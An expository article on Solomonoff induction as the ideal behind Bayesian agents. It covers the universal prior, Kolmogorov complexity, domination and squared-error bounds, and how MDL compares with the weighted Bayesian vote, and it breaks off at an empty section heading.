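# Bayesian rational agents as approximations of an ideal that weighs every program consistent with the past

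## Background: Bayesian agents and where their hypotheses come from

A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best expected result. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have long used it as a standard model of rational belief and choice. A well-known limitation of the model is that it starts from a list of hypotheses and a set of starting weights but includes no method for choosing either.

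Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, takes as its hypotheses all the computer programs that could have produced the observations so far. No real reasoner can work through them all, so the theory can be at best an ideal. Its defenders see ordinary Bayesian agents as more or less crude approximations of it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that any useful computable approach to induction approximates Solomonoff's in some way. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that the theory does not provide the universal predictor it was meant to.

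### Prior, update, choice

An agent is predicting the tosses of a coin that is either fair or two-headed. Before the first toss, it gives each hypothesis a weight, called its prior probability, such as 0.9 for "fair" and 0.1 for "two-headed". The fair coin lands heads half the time and the two-headed coin always does, so the agent's probability of heads is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. This average of all the hypotheses' predictions, in proportion to their current weights, is called a Bayesian mixture.

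Now the coin lands heads three times. The agent revises its weights by Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x)

Here H is a hypothesis, x is the evidence, P(x | H) is the probability of x under H, and P(x) is the weighted vote's probability for x. Three heads have a probability of 1/8 if the coin is fair, so that hypothesis contributes 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 to P(x). They have a probability of 1 if the coin is two-headed, so that hypothesis contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing each contribution by their sum, 0.2125, gives new weights of about 0.53 and 0.47. The probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0.55 to about 0.74.

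To choose an action, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Rathmanner and Hutter give a medical example that uses losses instead of gains. After a test, a patient has a 10% chance of having cancer. On a scale from 0 to 1, missing a real cancer is a loss of 1, and treating or re-testing a healthy patient is a loss of 0.01. Acting as if the patient has cancer then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and acting as if she doesn't has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. (They print 0.01 for the second figure, but the error doesn't change the decision.) So the agent should treat or re-test the patient even though she probably doesn't have cancer. A good decision depends on the probabilities of all the hypotheses, because considering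 only the most likely one can lead to the wrong action.

### What coherence leaves open

The best-known argument that beliefs should obey these rules is the Dutch book argument. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and gives no rain 0.6 as well. She would then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains, so she is sure to lose 20 cents. Beliefs are called coherent if they rule out sure losses of this kind.

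Rathmanner and Hutter accept the conclusion but grant that the argument rests on a questionable assumption, that bets reveal beliefs. A bluffing poker player, for example, bets high on a hand she expects to lose. They give more weight to a 1946 theorem by Richard Cox, who derived the ordinary rules of probability from a few conditions on degrees of belief. The main condition is that a single real number can express each degree of belief.

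Coherence concerns how beliefs fit together, and a perfectly coherent agent can still fail to learn an obvious pattern. Suppose the coin from the earlier example lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for a thousand tosses. The first tail reduces the weight of "two-headed" to zero and leaves all the weight on "fair", so the agent keeps giving heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss. Its arithmetic is correct, but it cannot learn the pattern because "the coin alternates" was never on its list of hypotheses, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight that starts at zero.

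The size of the starting weights also matters, though less drastically. An agent that begins with one chance in a million for the two-headed coin needs about twenty heads in a row before it finds the two hypotheses equally likely, while the first agent reached that point between the third head and the fourth. With enough evidence the difference becomes negligible, as long as no weight was zero, but an agent that has to act before then relies largely on its prior.

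Sterkenburg describes a "Bayesian establishment view" that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires only that agents have coherent beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule, though some Bayesians doubt that it requires even Bayes' rule. The prior expresses the agent's assumptions about what the world is like. Nobody can justify those assumptions in any absolute sense, and any choice of them will suit some circumstances and fail in others.

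Under the principle of indifference, an agent with no information gives every hypothesis the same probability. Its predictions then depend on what it counts as a hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a thousand draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. One agent gives equal probability to each of the 1,001 possible totals of black balls and, within each total, to each possible order. Another gives equal probability to each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Both agents follow the principle, but after 999 black balls in a row, the first gives another black ball a probability of 1000/1001, while the second still gives it one half, because the two remaining sequences have equal weight. The second agent never learns from its draws, whatever urn they come from. The principle can't be applied to an infinite list of hypotheses, because giving each one the same positive weight,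 however small, makes the total infinite.

The second agent's prior is also the assumption behind the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. Under that assumption, all learning methods do equally badly when averaged over all possible data. Rathmanner and Hutter call it absurd for the world we observe, which is full of structure. Sterkenburg concludes, more cautiously, that every learner must bring some restrictive assumption of its own. Both positions imply that a learner must favour some regularities before seeing any data. The dispute is over whether one way of favouring them is good enough for every purpose.

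### Every program as a hypothesis

Bayesian updating leaves open what the priors should be. Solomonoff proposed counting every program that could have produced the past as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs more starting weight (the universal prior). Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, presents this proposal as an ideal but uncomputable answer.

Hypotheses can be written as programs because any hypothesis definite enough to yield predictions amounts to a set of rules for working them out, and a computer can run any rules that a person could follow step by step. This claim about computers is the Church–Turing thesis. It has no proof, since "rules a person could follow" is an informal notion, but every serious attempt to make the notion precise has produced the same class of procedures. For example, "the coin alternates" becomes a program that prints 0 and 1 in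 turn, and "the coin is fair" becomes one that always gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be listed in order, starting with the shortest, so every program can have a positive weight while the weights still have a finite sum, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on do.

"The past" here is a record of behaviour that any process could have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes a learner who puts actions into a black box, receives outputs, and has to guess the program responsible. The box might contain the weather, or another player in a repeated game who has so far always copied the learner's previous move. In both cases, a program is consistent with the past if its output so far agrees with everything observed, and there are always infinitely many such programs. For example, "copy the last move" and "copy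 the last move until round 100, then do the opposite" both fit the other player's record.

A program is a finite string of bits that produces a sequence of outputs, or of probabilities for outputs, when run on a fixed machine. The machine is a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. The output can be far longer than the program. One line of code can print a thousand 9s, but a program that prints a thousand random digits has to contain the digits themselves.

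Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written for any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine, much as a household computer can run programs in a new language using an interpreter. "Every program" can therefore mean every program for one chosen universal machine, without excluding any computable hypothesis.

Suppose each program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The total is then infinite, because the weights of the 2ⁿ strings of length n add up to 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. Solomonoff ran into this problem at the start and first patched it with an ad hoc correction factor, as Gács and Vitányi (2011) recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*.

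A cleaner fix is to use a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to exactly 1. The sum can never exceed 1 for any prefix-free code. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down the results as bits, the sequence begins with a given program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. It cannot begin with two different programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, which add up to at most 1. This result is called Kraft's inequality.

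Another obstacle to checking programs against a record is the halting problem. Some programs never finish, and Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own text and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if the verdict is "finishes" and stopping if the verdict is "never finishes". Either verdict would be wrong. So when a candidate program has run for a week without printing its next bit, the bit may be a second away or may never come, and no general method can determine which.

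### From Carnap to Hutter

The scheme grew out of the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who hoped to ground probability in logic and who taught Solomonoff at the University of Chicago. In *Notes on Scientific Method*, Solomonoff credits him with the basic method. Carnap represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols, so with d kinds of symbol and strings of length n, there are dⁿ possible universes. He postulated a function that gave every string a probability, and he made predictions by computing the probabilities of the possible continuations. His first function could detect only the kind of regularity found in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Carnap regarded it as a beginning, but Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable method could do everything such a logic should do.

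Solomonoff added the computer. Grace Solomonoff (2026) writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy introduced Ray to the Turing machine in the early 1950s, and that he found it a revelation. All three attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, which gave artificial intelligence its name. According to Gács and Vitányi, McCarthy came close to the central idea there when he asked whether a machine that had printed the first part of a sequence would, by carrying on, produce a reasonable extrapolation of it. Nobody at the meeting took the idea further.

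Solomonoff set out a first version of the theory in a technical report in 1960 and a fuller one in a two-part paper in 1964. In the exploratory *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) offered several models of prediction and admitted that he had few rigorous results. One of the models sets the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Andrei Kolmogorov, who was interested in randomness and information, independently arrived at the same measure of description length, now called Kolmogorov complexity. His student Leonid Levin, in work published in 1970 and 1971, gave the theory definitions precise enough to support proofs. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi states that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and yield almost the same predictions, but that this distribution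 is incomputable.

In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined this work on prediction with expected utility theory to define an ideal agent named AIXI. The agent takes a weighted average over programs that could describe its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

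## Weighing every program consistent with the past

Solomonoff induction predicts by a weighted vote of all programs, and the universal prior supplies the starting weights, 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits. To turn these weights into predictions, we need the probability of a sequence of observations. Call the sequence x and write it in bits, so that x might be 0101. Its probability is the total weight of the programs that print it:

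M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

The output only has to begin with x, because the record so far may be the start of a longer one, so a program may keep printing after x or run forever. A program is minimal if it no longer prints x when its last bit is removed. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program again for every string of useless bits added to its end. The condition also keeps the sum from exceeding 1. If one program that prints x is the beginning of another, the longer one isn't minimal, so the minimal programs form a prefix-free code and Kraft's inequality applies.

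In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter defines M(x) equivalently as the probability that a universal machine prints a sequence beginning with x when its input comes from fair coin tosses. Simple patterns come up more often than complicated ones because fewer tosses have to land a particular way to produce them.

Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same weights from the principle of indifference. Suppose some program of at most 8 bits produces the observations, and we give all 256 strings of 8 bits the same prior probability. A 3-bit program is the beginning of 32 of those strings, since the other five bits can take any value without affecting the output. A 5-bit program is the beginning of 8 strings, and an 8-bit program matches only one. Short programs therefore get more weight even though we favoured no string. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification for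 Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because feeding the machine bits from sources other than a fair coin produces the same class of predictors, but the link between length and weight disappears.

### Deleting programs and rescaling the rest

Suppose there are only four programs, with the lengths shown here.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Share after 0101 | Share after 01010 |
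|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat 0 | 3 bits | 32/256 | 0 | 0 |
| repeat 01 | 5 bits | 8/256 | 8/10 | 8/9 |
| 0101 then zeros | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/10 | 1/9 |
| 0101 then ones | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/10 | 0 |

All four programs print 0 first, so the first observation does not change their weights. For the second bit, "repeat 0" has 32/42 of the total weight, so the vote gives another 0 a probability of about 0.76. The second bit is 1, which eliminates "repeat 0". After 0101, the other three programs remain, with weights in the ratio 8 : 1 : 1. Two of them, "repeat 01" and "0101 then zeros", print 0 next, so the vote gives 0 a probability of 0.9.

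If a 0 comes, it rules out "0101 then ones". Of the two remaining programs, "repeat 01" prints 1 next and "0101 then zeros" prints 0. Their weights give 1 a probability of 8/9.

This is Bayes' rule in a simple form. Each program gives the data a probability of either 1 or 0, so multiplying its weight by that probability either leaves the weight unchanged or eliminates the program. Dividing by the total then rescales the remaining weights. The ratio between two programs' weights depends only on their lengths until one of them fails to fit the data.

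The procedure is the same when every program is included. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0)/M(x), where x0 means x followed by 0. This is the share of the weight of all programs consistent with x that belongs to those that print 0 next.

"0101 then zeros" is a long program partly because it must spell out the data it fits. Rathmanner and Hutter use this to handle hypotheses that scientists invent after seeing the evidence. Ordinary Bayesian theory has no rule for assigning priors to such hypotheses. In Solomonoff induction, every computable hypothesis has a prior from the start, and one that merely copies complex evidence gets little weight because its program must be long. Rathmanner and Hutter's example is the Earth-centred model of the planets, to which astronomers added complicated epicycles to match the observations, before Copernicus put the sun at the centre.

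### Hypotheses that involve chance

Each of the four programs prints one fixed sequence. To represent chance, we let a program read more bits from its input as it runs, and treat those bits as coin tosses. For example, a 4-bit program that means "copy the rest of the input" behaves like a fair coin. It prints 0101 only if the next four bits are 0101, so the whole input is 8 bits long and has weight 2⁻⁸. This is the program's weight, 2⁻⁴, times the probability that a fair coin produces 0101, which is also 2⁻⁴.

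A program can similarly simulate a biased coin by reading two random bits at a time and printing 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so that it prints 1 with probability 1/4. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) defines the hypotheses in this way, including every probability distribution from which some Turing machine can generate sequences, given an endless supply of independent random bits.

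We can therefore group the inputs by the program at their beginning and add up the random bits that follow. The sum over programs becomes a mixture over distributions:

M(x) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(x) over all distributions ν

Here w(ν) is the starting weight of the distribution ν, and ν(x) is the probability that ν gives to a sequence beginning with x. (Some of these "distributions" have probabilities that sum to less than 1, because some programs stop printing.)

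In 1964, Solomonoff thought the first of his four models was probably equivalent to the other three. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the sum over programs and the mixture agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg gives a more exact theorem. Under some technical conditions, every universal machine with random input is equivalent to a mixture with some computable set of starting weights, and every such mixture is equivalent to some universal machine with random input.

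Deterministic programs can produce uncertain predictions even if nothing in the world is random. Rathmanner and Hutter describe someone facing two doors who knows that one hides a cat and the other a dog. If she is 60% confident that the cat is behind the first door, she assigns a probability of 0.6 to seeing a cat when she opens it, even though the outcome is certain under each of her two hypotheses.

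A program with a fixed output is either consistent with the past or not, but for probabilistic hypotheses consistency is a matter of degree. For example, no finite sequence of tosses can contradict the hypothesis that a coin is fair. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a hypothesis ν after the data x is proportional to w(ν) × ν(x), its prior weight times the probability it assigned to x. The data rule out a hypothesis only if it assigned them a probability of zero.

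Suppose we add the 4-bit fair-coin program to the four in the table. It starts with a weight of 16/256, twice that of "repeat 01". After 0101, its weight has fallen to 1/256, and the vote gives a probability of 9.5/11, or about 0.86, that the next bit is 0. The weight falls because sixteen different inputs consist of the fair-coin program and four more bits, and observing 0101 deletes fifteen of them. A chance hypothesis loses weight gradually because each observation removes some of its possible random inputs.

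### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. For a probability distribution μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The exact value of K depends on the choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg counts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, along with Solomonoff and Kolmogorov, as an independent founder of the theory built on this measure.

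A number k has a complexity of at most about 2 log₂ k bits plus a constant, so a million can be described in about 40 bits plus a constant, or fewer using its simple form, 10⁶. Most long strings have no such short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) consider a 512 × 512 colour image with 24 bits per pixel. If the pixels are random, the image's complexity is about 6.3 million bits. They estimate that interesting pictures often have a complexity only 10 to 100 times lower, which is still large.

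The universal prior gives a distribution μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Other programs that compute μ would add to this weight, but the shortest one alone is enough for the results that follow.

### Domination and the cost of not knowing the source

Suppose the observations come from an unknown source μ, which is one of the distributions in the mixture. The mixture never gives a sequence less than a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. This property is domination, and the proof takes two lines:

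M(x) = w(μ) × μ(x) + the contributions of all the other hypotheses

M(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x) = 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x), because no contribution is negative

If the shortest program for the source is 10 bits long, the Bayesian mixture assigns every sequence at least 1/1024 of the probability that the source assigns it. This is called domination, and Chernov and colleagues describe it as the most important property of a Bayesian mixture.

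It leads directly to a limit on log loss. Log loss charges a predictor −log₂ p for giving probability p to what happened. Giving it 1/2 costs 1 bit, giving it 1/8 costs 3 bits, and giving it 1 costs nothing. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the costs add up to −log₂ M(x) for the vote and −log₂ μ(x) for someone who knows the source. The difference is

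log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ)

If the source has a complexity of 100 bits, the vote loses at most 100 bits more than the informed predictor, however long the sequence is. If we define M by programs rather than by the mixture, the bound also includes a constant that depends on the machine. The bound applies to each individual sequence, including those the source would almost never produce.

Suppose the sequence in the four-program vote alternates forever. The vote predicts every bit correctly and with certainty except the second, fifth and sixth, to which it gives probabilities of 10/42, 9/10 and 8/9. The log losses for those three predictions are about 2.07, 0.15 and 0.17 bits, or 2.39 in total. The starting share of "repeat 01" was 8/42, and −log₂(8/42) is also about 2.39. The sixth bit eliminates the last competing program, so the vote has no further loss.

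The proof of domination requires only that the weight of μ is greater than zero. Sterkenburg therefore argues that domination explains the method's success, and that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds. However, the weights determine the size of the bound, and a larger weight gives a smaller bound. Because the weights can't sum to more than 1, lowering the bound for some hypotheses raises it for others. The universal prior gives smaller bounds to hypotheses with short programs.

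### The bound on squared error

A low total log loss suggests that the vote's probabilities are usually close to the true ones. Solomonoff proved a precise version of this in 1978. Hutter gives a proof in three steps.

The extra log loss is at most K(μ) bits on every sequence the source could produce, so its probability-weighted average over those sequences is also at most K(μ) bits. With natural logarithms instead of base-2, the bound is K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.693 K(μ).

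Second, the average splits into one part for each prediction. Each part is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra loss from using the wrong distribution for the next symbol. This divergence is never negative, so the parts can't cancel each other out.

Third, compare each divergence with the squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the vote gives it z, then

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

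The left side is the squared error summed over both possible symbols, since the vote's error is the same size for 0 as for 1. The right side is the divergence. Summing over all steps gives Solomonoff's bound, which limits the expected total squared error to at most K(μ) × ln 2, up to a constant that depends on the machine.

For a source of 100 bits, this comes to about 69, however long the sequence. Hutter's version of the result gives about 35 because he counts the error on only one of the two symbols. Each prediction in which the vote's probability for a 1 is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the total of 69, so there can be at most about 3,500 such predictions on average, even in an endless sequence.

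The infinite series of squared errors has a finite total, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The vote's probabilities therefore converge to the true ones with probability 1. However, Chernov and colleagues note that they can keep oscillating around the true probabilities on some exceptional sequences, including some that pass every computable test of randomness for the source.

The squared-error bound also leaves open how many wrong guesses the vote makes. Suppose a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities has an error probability of about 1/n² at step n, while the vote has one of about 1/n. The expected number of errors is then finite for the informed predictor and infinite for the vote. Hutter points out that Solomonoff's bound allows this, but his own theorem rules it out. If the informed predictor's expected number of errors is E, the vote's is at most H + √(2EH) higher,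 where H is about 0.693 × K(μ). For a source of 100 bits, that is about 1,250 extra errors (12%) when the informed predictor makes 10,000, and about 11,800 (1%) when it makes a million.

### How quickly the vote learns

We can infer little from these totals about any particular prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a long run of 1s, which might stand for black ravens. After n of them, the vote gives a 0 a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because "print n ones, then a zero" is a short program when n is easy to describe. So the vote gives a white raven a higher probability after 1,000,000 black ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution about simple numbers, and add that an observer who had lost count would average over the possible counts, which would smooth out these peaks.

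The vote can nevertheless give a probability close to 1 to the claim that all ravens are black. Some standard Bayesian models can't do this, because they spread the prior smoothly over every possible proportion of black ravens. Each exact proportion, including 100%, then starts with a probability of zero and stays there. The universal prior instead gives positive weight to hypotheses under which non-black ravens never occur. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the vote's probability for the generalisation approaches 1 if the observations come from a computable source that never produces a non-black raven.

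The bounds can also be far too pessimistic. In an example from Chernov and colleagues, a source repeats the same random image. The source has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows a total error in the millions, but any reasonable predictor would expect the same image after seeing it a few times. Their improved bound replaces the complexity of the source with its complexity given the observations so far, plus the complexity of the number of observations. After one image, almost nothing remains to be learned, so the bound on all later errors falls to a small constant.

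### What the bounds assume about the source

Solomonoff's squared-error bound applies only if the source is in the mixture. The only assumption *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes about the source is that it is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Nobody has to know which program. The source can be random and can change its behaviour over time, as long as a computable rule governs the probabilities.

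Rathmanner and Hutter think this is a very weak assumption because every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that it still restricts what the world may be like, and that this restriction is hard to evaluate. For example, no program can print the sequence whose nth bit records whether the nth program on a list of all programs ever halts, so the squared-error bound doesn't cover that sequence.

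The log-loss bound still applies, because its proof doesn't assume that μ produced the data. If μ is any computable method of prediction, the vote loses at most K(μ) bits more than μ on every sequence, computable or not. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, claims that Solomonoff's model performs well even in non-computable environments. The bound supports this claim only relative to computable methods. If none of them predicts a sequence well, the bound gives no reason to think that the vote will.

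Sterkenburg compares this argument to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody could prove induction will succeed but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. The assumption is now about predictors rather than nature, and is easier to accept because any method people can carry out is presumably computable.

But the constant can be large. If the best method needs a million-bit program, the vote may lose up to a million bits more than that method. This guarantee is useless on a record of a thousand bits, because giving each bit a probability of one half would lose only a thousand bits in total. Sterkenburg also points out that restricting the competition to computable methods excludes the vote itself, which no program can compute.

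## One best program or a weighted vote

A reasoner who has ranked programs by length can follow the best one or let them all vote. Occam's razor, read as a rule for selecting hypotheses, favours keeping only the simplest theory that fits the evidence. The opposite rule, to keep every theory that fits, is usually called the principle of Epicurus, after the ancient Greek philosopher. Sterkenburg traces the name to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Solomonoff's vote combines the two principles by keeping every consistent program but giving the shorter ones more weight.

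Following the single best program is much more common in practice than taking a weighted vote. Both methods eventually learn any source on their list of hypotheses, but following the best program can take exponentially longer.

### The rules

Let x be the record so far. The simplest version of the best-program rule finds the shortest program whose output begins with x and predicts whatever that program prints next. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, writes Km(x) for the length of this program and states the rule as predicting the next symbol a for which Km(xa) is smallest.

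If the hypotheses are probabilistic, the rule picks the hypothesis ν with the highest posterior weight, the one that maximises w(ν) × ν(x), and uses its probabilities for the next symbol. Statisticians call the chosen ν the maximum a posteriori estimate.

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which goes back to work by Chris Wallace and David Boulton in 1968 and Jorma Rissanen in 1978, picks the ν that minimises

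L(ν) + (−log₂ ν(x))

Here L(ν) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis ν, and −log₂ ν(x) is the number needed to encode the data x once ν is known. The second number equals the hypothesis's log loss on the data, so a hypothesis that predicts the data well encodes them in fewer bits.

If the starting weights are w(ν) = 2^(−L(ν)), this sum is minus the logarithm of w(ν) × ν(x), so minimising it maximises the posterior weight. When each hypothesis has a fixed output, the second term is zero if the data fit and infinite if they don't, so MDL selects the shortest consistent program.

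Suppose a coin lands heads three times out of four. A 4-bit program encodes the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and a 12-bit program encodes the hypothesis that it lands heads with probability 3/4. After 40 tosses with 30 heads, the fair-coin hypothesis needs 4 + 40 = 44 bits and the other needs 12 + 32.5 = 44.5, so MDL gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. After 44 tosses with 33 heads, the totals are 48 and 47.7, and MDL's probability jumps to 0.75. The weighted vote's probability moves only from about 0.61 to 0.64, because the two hypotheses have nearly equal weights at both points.

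### Eight hypotheses

The best-program rule has a precedent in the theory of language learning. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied learners that list all their hypotheses and always guess the first one that agrees with the data so far. He called this identification by enumeration. If the true hypothesis is on the list, and the data eventually contradict each wrong one ahead of it, the learner settles on the truth after finitely many changes of mind, though it can't tell when it has done so.

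The number of errors along the way can be large. Suppose there are eight hypotheses with equal weights. Hypothesis 1 predicts a 1 at the first step, hypothesis 2 predicts a 0 and then a 1, and so on up to hypothesis 7, which predicts six 0s and then a 1. Hypothesis 8, the true one, predicts only 0s.

A learner who follows the first surviving hypothesis starts with hypothesis 1 and predicts a 1. She sees a 0 instead, so she moves to hypothesis 2, which predicted that 0 but predicts a 1 next. This repeats until she reaches hypothesis 8, after seven errors.

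The majority vote does much better on the same sequence. At the first step, seven of the eight hypotheses predict a zero, and at the second, six of the remaining seven do. The vote is tied only at the seventh step, when hypotheses 7 and 8 are left, so it makes at most one error.

The learner's list was unlucky, since hypothesis 8 could have come first. If she orders the hypotheses at random, she makes an error at step k only when hypothesis k comes before all the later ones, which has probability 1/(9 − k). Her expected number of errors is then 1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1/2, or about 1.7. But a ranking by program length isn't random, and a source can have many shorter rivals that fail one at a time.

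### How many errors each rule can make

For hypotheses with fixed outputs, both limits follow from counting what each error eliminates. Each time the best-program rule makes an error, it eliminates at least the hypothesis it was following, so it makes at most as many errors as there are hypotheses ranked ahead of the truth. The weights sum to at most 1, so if the truth has starting weight w, at most 1/w hypotheses can have a weight of w or more. One of these is the truth itself, so the rule makes at most 1/w − 1 errors.

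When the weighted vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that made the wrong prediction, and these are eliminated. After m errors, the remaining weight is at most 2⁻ᵐ. The true program is never eliminated, so the remaining weight is always at least its weight w, and m is at most log₂(1/w).

For a true program of 20 bits, w is 2⁻²⁰, so the vote makes at most 20 errors and the best-program rule at most 1,048,575. In the example with eight hypotheses, the limits are 3 errors for the vote and 7 for the best-program rule, which reaches its limit.

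When all the weights are equal, computer scientists call the vote the halving algorithm. It works only if some hypothesis is never wrong, because one error eliminates a hypothesis for good. In 1989, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth presented the weighted-majority algorithm, which removes this requirement. In its simplest form, every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and each error halves the weight of the hypothesis that made it.

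Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong prediction and is now halved, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of its previous value. With N hypotheses, the total after M errors by the vote is at most N × (3/4)ᴹ. If the best hypothesis has made m errors, it alone still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, so

(1/2)ᵐ ≤ N × (3/4)ᴹ, which gives M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

Suppose there are a thousand hypotheses and the best one makes 10 errors. The weighted vote then makes at most 48. A learner who always follows the hypothesis with the fewest errors so far could make as many as 10,999, because she could make 11 errors following each of the other 999 hypotheses and 10 following the best one.

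### Poland and Hutter's bounds

The counting argument no longer works when hypotheses give probabilities, because the data may never rule out a wrong one. Poland and Hutter (2005) prove bounds for this case in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*. They assume that the hypotheses are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and include the source of the data.

Two ways to predict with MDL are the static and dynamic methods. The static method selects the best hypothesis for the record so far and uses its probabilities. The dynamic method extends the record by each possible next symbol, finds the best hypothesis for each extended record, and compares the scores of these hypotheses. Unlike the dynamic method, the static method needs only one search per prediction, and it is the usual choice in practice.

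Solomonoff's bound says that the vote's expected total squared error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the source. Poland and Hutter prove a bound of 1/w + ln(1/w) for dynamic MDL with its scores rescaled to sum to 1, and a bound of 21/w for static MDL. If w is 2⁻²⁰, the bounds are about 14 for the vote, just over a million for dynamic MDL and about 22 million for static MDL. All three are finite, so each method's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

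Poland and Hutter show that, without further assumptions, even a better proof couldn't lower the large upper bound on MDL's error by more than a constant factor. Their construction is almost the same as the example with eight hypotheses. At each of the first seven steps, some surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 and another predicts a 1. Both have a weight of 1/8, so dynamic MDL gives each symbol a probability of 1/2. The squared error, summed over both symbols, is 1/2 at each step and 3.5 in total, against about 1.05 for the vote. With a thousand hypotheses of the same kind, the totals are 499.5 and about 1.3.

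Their other example uses only coins. The true coin is fair, and the other N land heads with probabilities of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. All N + 1 coins have equal weights. MDL's expected total squared error is at least (N − 4)/84, so it again grows in proportion to 1/w.

Poland and Hutter still regard this case as tolerable. The error on a single prediction shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of tosses, and the total becomes large only because the error shrinks slowly over a long time. But in the example with eight hypotheses, the error doesn't shrink at all until the last rival fails. A learner with a million such rivals would be no better at guessing after 900,000 steps than at the start.

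### When the rules nearly agree

If the best hypothesis has 1 − δ of the current weight, the vote's probability for any symbol differs from that hypothesis's by at most δ, because the other hypotheses together have only δ of the weight. The two rules can therefore differ substantially only while those other hypotheses have substantial weight. If each hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no, the two rules agree once one hypothesis has more than half the weight.

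In the four-program vote described earlier, "repeat 0" starts with about three quarters of the weight, and "repeat 01" has at least 80% once "repeat 0" has failed. The single best program and the weighted vote therefore give the same guess at every step, and both are wrong only about the second bit.

The worst cases need many rivals that have at least as much weight as the truth and that agree with it for different lengths of time. These cases cannot occur if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the starting weights fall off quickly enough along the list. The error on each prediction then shrinks quickly, according to results by Jonathan Li and Tong Zhang that Poland and Hutter cite. When Poland and Hutter wrote, nobody had found equally general conditions for sources with memory.

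The gap between MDL and the weighted vote also narrows for the smooth families of hypotheses that statisticians often use, such as coins with any bias from 0 to 1. The vote's total squared error then grows with the logarithm of the number of observations instead of staying bounded. According to *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, MDL's losses behave similarly under suitable conditions, including a specific choice of prior.

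### The coding theorem

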